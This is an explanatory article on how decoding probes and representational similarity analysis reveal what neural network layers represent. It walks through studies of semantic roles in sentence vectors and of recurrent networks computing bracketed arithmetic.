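# Finding what each layer of a neural network represents: decoding and similarity experiments

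## What decoding and similarity analyses measure

A trained neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every number these calculations produce, but usually no engineer chose what each number should represent. Decoding analysis and similarity analysis are two methods for finding out what the numbers represent.

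Both methods begin with stimuli, inputs that an experimenter chooses for their known properties. In a decoding analysis, the experimenter trains a small classifier to predict one of those properties from the numbers inside the network. In a similarity analysis, the experimenter works out which stimuli produce similar numbers. Neuroscientists developed both methods to study brains, and from about 2016 machine learning researchers applied them widely to networks that process language and images.

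### Layers, units and activation vectors

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a single number, its activation, by multiplying the numbers it receives from other units by weights set during training, adding up the products and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. For a given stimulus, the activations of all the units in a layer form a list called the activation vector. In a layer of 500 units, this vector has 500 numbers, or equivalently is a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A feature is a property of the stimulus that the network may represent in these activations, such as the shape of an object or the grammatical number of a noun.

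A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, combining each new element with the network's activation vector from the previous step. A feature can therefore be present in a layer at one step and absent from it at the next.

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, and each filter computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one map, called a channel.

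A transformer, the design behind current large language models, processes all the words of a text in parallel. An operation called attention mixes information from other words into each word's vector. Each layer adds its result to the vector from the layer below, so every word has one activation vector per layer.

### Decoding

An experimenter could use the following procedure to test whether one layer of a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural (its grammatical number).

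1. Write a few thousand sentences, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and keep the two halves alike in length, vocabulary and topic.
2. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change during the experiment.
3. Feed in each sentence and record the layer's activation vector next to the correct label.
4. Set some of the sentences aside, and train a probe on the rest. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts the feature from the activation vector.
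5. Score the probe on the sentences that played no part in its training.
6. Compare the score with chance.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For an activation vector h it computes

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w holds one weight for each unit and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels receive high probability. The equation w·h + b = 0 describes a flat boundary through the space of activation vectors, and the probe answers "plural" on one side of it and "singular" on the other. High accuracy means that such a boundary exists and that it holds for new sentences. Researchers then say that the feature is linearly decodable.

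In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes probing with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output, with f_l(x) as the activation vector at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted feature z. The probe's score depends on g and its training data as well as on f, so an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, for example, means little without a comparison.

The easiest baseline for a probe to beat is chance, which is 50 per cent with two equally common labels. But if four in five test sentences have a singular subject, a probe can reach 80 per cent by always predicting "singular". Belinkov also lists harder baselines, including a probe on static word vectors (which are the same wherever a word occurs) and a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The probe on the random copy often does surprisingly well. To get a rough upper limit, some researchers measure how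 well people do on the task, or train a separate model to predict the feature directly from the input.

The choice of test stimuli matters as much as the baseline. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would work on recordings from almost any visual area, including the retina, because any two pictures differ in many ways. Adding more pictures does not help if the same ones are used for training and testing, since a linear decoder has one weight per recording channel and can fit the peculiarities of each picture. To support the conclusion that the area separates the two categories, the decoder must succeed on cats and dogs that were not in the training pictures. New test stimuli are even more important in an artificial network, where the same input normally produces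 exactly the same activation vector every time, so retesting on a training stimulus gives no new information.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading a probe's weights as a map of which units carry the feature, because a large weight can fall on a channel that has no information about it. In their example, two recording channels share the same noise, but only the first contains the signal. The decoder gives the second channel a large negative weight because subtracting it removes the noise from the first.

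### Representational similarity analysis

In a decoding analysis, the experimenter has to choose the feature in advance, and each probe tests one feature. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes how a layer arranges the whole set of stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, divide RSA of a brain region into three steps, which apply directly to a layer.

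The experimenter first records an activation vector for every stimulus, then computes how different the two vectors are for every pair of stimuli and enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix. A common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation between the vectors, which is 0 for perfectly correlated vectors, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly negatively correlated ones (Kriegeskorte, 2009, *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*).

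The last step is to correlate the entries of this matrix with those of another. The second matrix may come from a different layer, a different network, a brain scan or people's judgments of similarity. It may also express a hypothesis, in which case the experimenter can write it down without recording anything. For example, if a layer represented only colour, all pairs of the same colour would have dissimilarity 0 and all other pairs would have the same higher value, such as 1.

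The rows and columns of every matrix stand for stimuli, so the matrices can be compared without matching units. A layer of 500 units and a brain region with 3,000 recording sites both yield a 100-by-100 matrix for 100 stimuli. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to RSA, uses the same idea to score how alike two layers' patterns of similarity are on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A worked example

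A red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle make six pairs of stimuli. The second column below lists hypothetical dissimilarities for these pairs in one layer.

| Pair | Layer | Colour hypothesis | Shape hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
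| Red square, blue circle | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The layer's column correlates 0.99 with the colour hypothesis and −0.38 with the shape hypothesis, but shape still has a small effect in the expected direction. Among the pairs that differ in colour, those with the same shape are slightly closer (0.8) than those that differ in both (0.9). The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that the layer has no information about shape or pushes stimuli of the same shape apart.

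The correlation with shape is negative because of the design. No two different stimuli share both colour and shape, so every pair that is close under one hypothesis is distant under the other, and the two hypothesis columns correlate −0.5 with each other. A layer that followed colour perfectly and ignored shape would score −0.5 for shape, so −0.38 is a slight sign that this layer represents shape. A regression on both hypotheses at once shows the effect of shape: each entry in the layer's column equals 0.1, plus 0.7 if the colours differ, plus 0.1 if the shapes differ.

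RSA correlations of this kind rank features relative to one another but do not show whether a feature is present or absent. A larger design weakens the correlation between the colour and shape hypotheses. With k colours crossed with k shapes and one image of each combination, that correlation is −1/k, or −0.1 when k is 10.

Probing the same layer could lead to quite a different conclusion. If the dissimilarities are 1 minus a correlation, these values guarantee that a flat boundary can separate the two squares from the two circles. A shape probe could therefore classify all four stimuli correctly, but it might not work on a green square.

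Four stimuli are also far too few for a statistical test. The standard check, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, is to shuffle the stimulus labels many times and see how often a shuffled matrix correlates as strongly as the real one. Four labels have only 24 possible orderings, and 8 of them leave the colour pairs intact and give the same correlation of 0.99, so a correlation this high would occur by chance one time in three.

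Brain recordings show the same gap between the two methods. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a study by Brouwer and Heeger of how two areas of the human visual cortex respond to colours. In V1, an early area, the responses to each colour clustered tightly enough for a decoder to identify the colour. But the distances between responses followed the differences people perceive only in V4, a later area, where orange was near red and far from blue. Decoding scores alone would have shown that both areas carry information about colour, but not that they arrange it differently.

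The two methods are more closely related mathematically than these cases suggest. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity scores amount to an average over linear decoders. One fits the best linear decoder for each of many possible target features in both systems, measures how well the two decoders' outputs agree, and averages the results across targets. A high score therefore means that linear readouts from the two systems agree on average, but they may still disagree on the particular feature an experimenter cares about.

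### From brain scans to network layers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers at first mostly studied where activity went up or down. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare neuroscience with network research, pattern decoding shifted the question to what information the activity contains. In 2005, for example, Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of a visual stimulus from brain activity.

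Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the probe back to this work and say it entered machine learning in 2016, when several groups adopted it. Belinkov finds examples from 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on static word vectors.

Similarity analysis is older. Psychologists were comparing patterns of similarity by 1970, and Kriegeskorte notes that Laakso and Cottrell applied the idea to the hidden units of small artificial networks in 2000. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini made it a general framework and named it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to compare systems even though nobody can say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which voxel, or which neuron in one animal corresponds to which neuron in another. Comparing dissimilarity matrices doesn't require matching individual units, voxels or neurons.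 Kriegeskorte's 2009 review describes a comparison of humans and monkeys viewing the same pictures. In the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, the two species' matrices correlated, even though the human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from single cells. Several computational models of vision failed to reproduce the pattern.

This framework applied to deep networks without modification. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition* (2016) used 118 images to compute one 118-by-118 matrix for each layer of a network, one for each brain region, and one for each millisecond of a magnetic recording of brain activity. The researchers could then compare any layer with any brain region or any moment in the recording.

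Later decoding work was modeled on the layer-by-layer experiment that Alain and Bengio (2016) reported in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear probe to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained every probe to predict the same categories as the network. The probes sent no signal back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

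In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.77 about halfway through the network and 0.31 after the last block. The error fell at almost every step, even though training directly pushes only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

Part of that drop may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 numbers per image in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of inputs can't explain the whole drop.

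The result looks paradoxical at first, because a layer cannot add information about the image. If X, Y and Z form a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Everything that the last layer contains about the photograph was already in the pixels. What changes with depth is the format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as a page of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person in danger could only make use of the image.

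In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Random mixing followed by a nonlinear function can make categories easier to separate, so a good probe score does not prove that the network learned anything.

Researchers still use much the same set-up on language models. *LPASS* (2025), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, describes the typical version as a linear classifier after each layer that predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

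### Four claims

In published work, researchers often use a probe's accuracy to draw conclusions about what a network does. This inference involves four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A score clearly above chance on new stimuli establishes the weakest claim, that a feature can be decoded. A low score is harder to interpret, since a linear probe can miss a feature that is present in a more complicated format.

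Decoding a feature from a layer doesn't establish that the network supplies it. A flexible probe with enough training data may learn the task by itself, using the activations only to tell the stimuli apart. Researchers test for this with selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with arbitrary labels. The feature may also have been easy to decode from the input already, or random layers like those in Alain and Bengio's untrained network may have made it so. Researchers can probe the raw input and an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the accuracy is left for training to explain.

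It is hard to tell from a graph of probe accuracy by layer which layer represents a feature. A sufficiently powerful probe can recover from an early layer anything that a later layer contains, by the data processing inequality. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of inferring that a layer represents a feature because a probe can decode it. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity, though the retina does not recognise objects. Differences between layers appear only when the experimenter limits the probe, usually to a linear one, and they then show where the feature is easy to read. Many researchers defend the linear limit as a stand-in for what the next stage of processing could extract. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that each layer of a language network nearly always transforms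 its input nonlinearly, so the next layer may be able to use a feature that the linear probe misses.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the feature to produce its output. Neither a probe nor an RSA correlation can establish this alone. The experimenter trains the probe after the network is finished, so the probe has no effect on the network's output. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of a brain's computation, and the same is true of an artificial network. To test whether the network uses the feature, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by ablation, which is switching off a unit, a direction or a layer and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Such precise interventions are rarely possible in brains, and He and colleagues consider them the great advantage of artificial networks.

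## Semantic roles in sentence vectors: Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016)

In the mid-2010s, many language systems turned a sentence into a single activation vector, called a sentence embedding, and used it for tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. If the vector captures the sentence's meaning, it should encode who did what to whom. Linguists describe the participants in a verb's action using semantic roles, such as agent for the one who acts and patient for the one acted on.

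Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed using probes to test sentence vectors for semantic information. For example, a probe given the vector for "The dog didn't bark, but chased the cat" should be able to recover that the dog did the chasing and that no barking happened.

Existing tests could not settle the question because they allowed shortcuts. In SICK, a common benchmark at the time, a system had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. But checking only for a negation word identifies 86.4 per cent of the contradictions.

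### Sentences that share their words

To remove such shortcuts, Ettinger and colleagues designed pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words in different roles. In their main example, the probe predicts whether "professor" is the agent of "recommend".

| Professor is the agent | Words that differ | Professor is not the agent |
|---|---|---|
| the professor recommended the student | none | the student recommended the professor |
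| the administrator was recommended by the professor | none | the professor was recommended by the administrator |
| the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended | none | the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended |
| the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher | liked, hired | the school that hired the professor recommended the researcher |

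A probe can't solve this task by checking which words occur. It can't rely on the position of "professor" either, since the word comes last in one positive sentence and first in another. Neighbouring words can also mislead, because the positive sentence in the last row contains "the school recommended" although the school recommends nobody.

Negation needs a different design, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "not". Ettinger and colleagues therefore put a negation in both sentences and changed its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. The professor recommends the researcher in "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher", but not in "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher". The professor is the agent of "recommend" in both, so a role probe should output yes for both, while a probe for whether the professor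 recommends anyone should output yes only for the first.

This pair still contains a small clue. English uses the bare form of a verb after "did not", so one sentence has "recommended" and the other has "recommend", and a probe could learn that difference without representing scope.

### The pilot experiment

Ettinger and colleagues tested the method on a much simpler set of sentences, which varied only between active and passive. They compared three ways of producing a sentence vector:

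- GloVe gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and the sentence vector is the average over the words.
- Paragram also averages 300-number word vectors, but its developers trained them to give paraphrases similar averages.
- Skip-Thought is a recurrent network that learned to predict the sentences before and after the current one. Its vector has 2,400 numbers.

For each task they trained a logistic regression on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

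| Task | GloVe | Paragram | Skip-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "school" occur? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Does a noun for a human occur? | 99.9 | 90.5 | 99.0 |
| Is "school" the agent? | 47.98 | 48.57 | 91.15 |

The second task used different human nouns for training and testing, so the probe had to recognise the category. In the third task, every sentence contained "school", either as agent or as patient.

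The two averaging methods had to fail the third task. The average of n word vectors is

s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. "The school helped the professor" and "the professor helped the school" therefore have exactly the same vector, and any probe gives both the same answer. One of the two answers is always wrong, so accuracy on such pairs is 50 per cent. Random guessing on 500 sentences usually lands within two or three points of that, as both averaging methods did.

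Skip-Thought's score of 91.15 per cent shows that its vector contains more information than the list of words. But Ettinger and colleagues point out that a fairly simple rule about word order could solve this version of the task. In an active sentence, "school" is the agent if it comes before the verb, and in a passive sentence if it follows "by". The pilot had no relative clauses, which would have made this rule fail, so the score is evidence that the vector encodes word order, and only possibly that it encodes semantic roles.

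The study also tested only one vector per sentence, so its results don't show what each layer represents. An averaged vector is computed without layers, and for Skip-Thought the researchers probed only the final sentence vector. Of the four claims, the pilot supports only the first, that a feature can be decoded.

### Word order from averaged vectors

In the same month, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) published *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, which presented probes for three simpler properties: a sentence's length, which words it contains and which of two words comes first. They used Wikipedia sentences and compared averaged word vectors with a recurrent network that learned to compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct the sentence from it.

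The probe predicted word order with up to 91 per cent accuracy from the recurrent network's vectors and 70 per cent from averaged vectors, even though averaging discards word order. The probe also received the vectors of the two words it had to order, and some English words usually come before others. When Adi and colleagues trained the probe on the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy with averaged vectors dropped to chance. Most of the 70 per cent therefore came from the usual order of words in English rather than from the sentence vector.

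Averaged vectors also did well on sentence length, with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy on an eight-way choice where always guessing the most common answer gives about 20 per cent. In this case the vector does contain the information. If word vectors point in roughly independent directions around zero, they partly cancel when averaged, so the average of n word vectors has a length roughly proportional to 1/√n. The probe can estimate the number of words from that length. Adi and colleagues confirmed that replacing every word with a random one lowered accuracy only slightly.

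### The 2018 follow-up

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, carried out a plan from the 2016 paper to generate sentences with a program instead of collecting them. They cite the 70 per cent result as a further sign that natural text contains biases a probe can exploit. Their program starts from a description of an event, which lists the verb, its agent and patient, the tense, the voice, any negation and any relative clause. An experimenter can require or forbid any part of this description. The program fills in the rest from its vocabulary and turns the description into a sentence by fixed rules, so the roles need no human labelling.

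The vocabulary contains only nouns for people and verbs that can take any of them as agent or patient, which keeps the sentences plausible. No sentence has more than one relative clause. A typical output is "the doctors that helped the lawyers are being recommended by the student".

In the new role task, the probe must decide whether a given noun is the agent of a given verb in a given sentence. The noun and verb change from item to item, so the probe receives them as inputs along with the sentence vector. A linear probe would not work here because it would add a fixed score for the noun to a score for the sentence, so the noun's effect could not depend on the sentence. Ettinger and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 items and tested on 1,000.

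In the negation task, each sentence has two verbs and one negation, and the probe predicts whether a given verb is negated. Adverbs separate the negation from its verb, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". Both verbs here end in "-ing", which removes the clue in the 2016 pair.

The researchers added three checks against shortcuts:

- The test items for the role task use noun-verb combinations that never occur as a combination in training, and those for the negation task use new adverbs. A probe that memorises phrases will fail.
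- Averaged word vectors should score at chance on every task that depends on word order. A higher score would show that the words alone give away the answer.
- Random vectors replace first the sentence vectors and then the vectors for the noun and verb. Accuracy fell to chance on every task in both cases, so neither input was enough without the other.

Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik tested averaged word vectors and four recurrent encoders, each of which represents a sentence with 2,400 numbers. SDAE was trained to reconstruct a sentence from a corrupted copy. Two of the encoders are versions of Skip-Thought, one that processes sentences only forwards and one that processes them in both directions. InferSent was trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent on every test.

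| Task | Averaged vectors | SDAE | Skip-Thought, forwards | Skip-Thought, both directions | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb occurs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Noun and verb both occur | 97.1 | 79.8 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| Noun before verb | 55.0 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| Noun is agent | 51.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 50.1 |
| Verb is negated | 50.9 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 74.7 | 97.2 |

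The averaged vectors scored close to chance where they should, but slightly above it on word order. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to a slight bias from always asking about a noun and a verb.

No encoder did well on roles. InferSent scored at chance, even though judging what follows from a sentence ought to require knowing who did what. The other three scored 62 to 64 per cent, which is clearly above chance with 1,000 test items but far below Skip-Thought's 91 per cent in the pilot. The two experiments differ in several ways, including relative clauses, new noun-verb combinations and a different kind of probe, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. All four recurrent encoders still scored above 86 per cent on word order, so the probe could recover the order of noun and verb from their vectors much better than the roles. A larger training set might have helped it recover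 more.

The negation scores are much higher, up to 99.0 per cent, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models simply link "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs come between them. This would also explain why the version of Skip-Thought that reads in both directions scores lower, because its backward half reaches the verb before the negation. The lower score may also be due to each half representing the sentence with only 1,200 numbers.

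### Ten tasks on natural sentences

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used sentences from books to build ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. The tasks cover properties such as sentence length, tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether a word has been replaced, but none of them tests semantic roles.

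The results show that shortcuts are hard to remove from natural text. Conneau and colleagues trained a probe to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, and used different main verbs in the training and test sentences. Averaged word vectors still reached 89.1 per cent, because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the verbs. On subject number, averaged vectors reached 82.1 per cent and one untrained recurrent encoder reached 85.8 per cent.

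In a hand check of 200 sentences, the automatic parser had labelled subject number correctly in only 88.0 per cent. Yet an encoder trained to produce parse trees scored 95.1 per cent against the parser's labels, higher than correct answers would have scored. The same parser had supplied the encoder's training data, so the encoder had learned to repeat the parser's mistakes.

### Roles and negation in newer models

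Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, applied both similarity analysis and decoding to four transformers: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared the vector for a sentence such as "the lawyer saved the author" with the vectors for its passive version, which has the same meaning, and for "the author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive version was, although people who rated the same sentences judged the passive version closer. Roles may still have a weak influence on the vectors, as with shape in the earlier colour and shape example.

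For the decoding test, Denning and colleagues wrote sentences with 12 different structures and trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. Accuracy on structures left out of training was mostly below 60 per cent. A classifier that used the attention weights of one part of BERT, which determine how much each word draws on the others, reached 79 per cent.

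The sentence vectors may have scored low partly because the classifier received the difference between the two vectors. Suppose one direction in the layer has the value +1 when the man acts and −1 when the woman acts. Two sentences with the same roles then differ by 0 along this direction, and two with opposite roles differ by +2 or −2. A linear classifier cannot separate 0 from both +2 and −2 with a single flat boundary, so it could miss a role that a probe on single sentences would find.

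Probes on single sentences do find semantic roles in recent models. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models on 2,400 sentences each, with every person appearing in both roles and both positions. They probed one layer, about three quarters of the way through each network. A linear probe at the sentence's last token identified the role with 97.5 to 98.9 per cent accuracy when it had been trained on the same pair of people, such as doctor and nurse.

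On a pair missing from training, accuracy at that position fell to 28.3 per cent, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up. A likely problem is that their probe, unlike the 2018 probe, receives no information about which of the two people the label refers to. When they probed the vector at the person's own word, which removes this ambiguity, accuracy on unseen pairs was 59.4 to 64.4 per cent. The near-perfect scores therefore don't establish a code for "agent" that works for any noun.

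*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reverses the procedure and predicts the sentence vector from the words and their roles. Its model explained 96 to 97 per cent of the variance in sentence vectors from ModernBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For sentences with nouns in roles that were absent from training, it explained about 94 to 96 per cent. These figures include variance due to the words themselves, so they do not isolate the contribution of the roles.

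Identifying the scope of a negation remains harder than detecting the negation word. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried to extract function vectors, which summarise a task that a language model has picked up from examples in its prompt. They succeeded for the task of finding negation words but had more difficulty with scope. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that even models with components that process negation correctly often answer questions about it wrongly, because attention in late layers favours simple shortcuts.

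## Nested arithmetic in recurrent networks: Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018)

The experiments on sentence vectors probed each network once, after it had processed the whole sentence. A recurrent network produces a new activation vector after every word, so an experimenter can also probe it word by word and follow a calculation as it develops. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017; journal version 2018) did this in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* to test which of two step-by-step procedures a network follows. They called their probes diagnostic classifiers.

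Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema's networks processed sums with brackets instead of English sentences. Every bracketed sum has one correct value, and so does each of its parts, whereas the meaning of an English sentence is hard to define exactly. An experimenter can also write down every step of a method for calculating the value of a sum.

### Two ways to calculate a bracketed sum

This artificial language's vocabulary is the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its value. For example, (10 − (5 + 3)) means 2.

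The network receives the symbols one at a time, from left to right. Hupkes and colleagues described two procedures that calculate an expression's value in this order. The expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1, shows how the two differ.

The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the procedure puts its current result and operator on a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, and starts again from 0. In the example, it stores 5 and the minus sign, works out 2 − 3 = −1 and adds 7 to get 6. It then retrieves 5 and the minus sign and calculates 5 − 6 = −1.

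The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, as if the expression were written without brackets, as 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. The total is 5, then 3, then 6 and finally −1. The procedure also keeps track of its mode, which is either adding or subtracting. A minus sign reverses the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

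The table shows what each procedure holds after every symbol.

| Symbol | Cumulative total | Mode for the next number | Recursive result | Results on the recursive stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | add | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | add | 5 | 0 |
| − | 5 | subtract | 5 | 0 |
| ( | 5 | subtract | 0 | 0, 5 |
| ( | 5 | subtract | 0 | 0, 5, 0 |
| 2 | 3 | subtract | 2 | 0, 5, 0 |
| − | 3 | add | 2 | 0, 5, 0 |
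| 3 | 6 | add | −1 | 0, 5, 0 |
| ) | 6 | subtract | −1 | 0, 5 |
| + | 6 | subtract | −1 | 0, 5 |
| 7 | −1 | subtract | 6 | 0, 5 |
| ) | −1 | subtract | −1 | 0 |
| ) | −1 | add | −1 | none |

Both procedures give the right answer, so the output cannot show which one the network follows. But their intermediate results differ. After "3", for example, the cumulative total is 6 and the recursive result is −1.

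### From a procedure to a probe

Each column of numbers in the table gives a probe a target for every time step. The experimenter pairs the activation vector h_t after each symbol t with the value that the procedure holds at that moment. A linear probe then predicts

value_t = w·h_t + b,

with the same weights w and constant b at every step. A probe trained on the cumulative totals tests one procedure, and a probe trained on the recursive results tests the other. Hupkes and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the mode.

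All these probes are linear. The network's output layer is also linear, so the network has to represent the final answer linearly by the last symbol.

In a recurrent network with one layer, the stages of processing are time steps, so the experimenter asks when the network holds a value rather than which layer holds it.

### The networks

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), all with 15 hidden units. In a simple recurrent network, the activation vector after symbol t is

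h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b),

where x_t is the vector for that symbol and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. This recalculates every unit at every step, which makes it hard to preserve a number while brackets go by. A GRU adds gates that control how much each unit changes:

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ c_t,

where c_t is a candidate for the new vector, z_t is the update gate, with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. A unit whose gate is 1 keeps its old activation. A separate reset gate controls how much the previous vector contributes to the candidate.

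The training set contained expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, with 3,000 for each length. The test expressions had up to nine numbers, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets. Three of the simple networks failed even on expressions with three numbers, and it is unclear how much structure the other 17 learned. Most GRUs generalised well, and their error grew slowly with length.

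The study also covered recursive neural networks, which are given the bracket structure and combine two parts and an operator at a time. Six of the eight networks classified one expression as larger than, smaller than or equal to another with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the other two performed at chance. The networks' vectors had only two numbers, so the researchers could plot every step on a plane. Because the design fixes the order of calculation, they only had to find out how the network carried out each step, whereas with a GRU they first had to find out what the steps were.

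### Why inspecting single units was not enough

Before training any probes, Hupkes and colleagues plotted the activation of each of the 15 units in the best GRU. Two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative procedure would switch between adding and subtracting. One of them clearly influenced the output, but the other barely did. A third unit responded to minus signs and seemed to have other functions as well. A fourth might have tracked how far a minus sign's effect extends.

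These plots suggested hypotheses but were not enough to settle them. A person can compare only a few plots by eye, and doing so doesn't produce a score. Inspecting units one at a time also misses values that several units encode together, and the plots are hard to interpret when one unit encodes several things. A probe uses all 15 units together and can be scored on any number of expressions.

Probe weights can also be misleading. In her thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) trained a probe to predict whether the current symbol is within the scope of a minus sign, meaning the part of the expression that the sign reverses. The probe gave large weights to several units, but one unit was enough for almost perfect accuracy when Hupkes set all the other weights to zero.

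### The probes favour the cumulative procedure

Hupkes and colleagues tested the best GRU on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers. The probe's values had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive results, or about 90 and 27 per cent shared variance. The mode probe was 98 to 100 per cent accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent accurate on those with nine.

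The two procedures often hold the same value, and in the table they agree after 5 of the 13 symbols. The correlation of 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network is partly recursive.

The two procedures agree completely on left-branching expressions, where all the brackets open at the start, such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2). The recursive procedure then has only zeros to store, and the running result in both procedures is 3, 2, 7, 3 and 1 after each of the five numbers in turn. High accuracy on these expressions therefore supports both procedures equally.

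Right-branching expressions, in which all the brackets close at the end, distinguish the procedures much better. For (3 + (1 + (−2 + (4 + 3)))), the cumulative totals are 3, 4, 2, 6 and 9, while the recursive procedure starts again from 0 at each new bracket. But the cumulative probes did poorly on these expressions, although they did extremely well on left-branching ones. The evidence for the cumulative procedure therefore comes mainly from expressions of mixed shape.

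### Where the cumulative procedure does not fit

The low scores on right-branching expressions are surprising because these expressions should be easy for the cumulative procedure. Their brackets close only after the last number, so no stored mode affects the answer. In a left-branching expression, a bracket closes before each new operator, and the procedure needs the stored mode every time. The GRU showed the opposite pattern. Its answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the probe may have failed there because the network no longer encoded the correct total.

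Hupkes later proposed that the network stores the mode only when a bracket follows a minus sign. A left-branching expression then needs no stack, since every bracket opens before the first minus sign. In a right-branching expression with several minus signs, modes accumulate on the stack. They go unused because no number follows the closing brackets, but the network must store them in case one does.

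To follow this revised procedure, a network has to track whether it is inside the scope of a minus sign and how many brackets must close before it is outside again. Probes recovered both features with high accuracy from nearly all the gated networks. In the worked example, 2 and 7 are in the scope of one minus sign and 3 is in the scope of two, so the 3 counts as positive.

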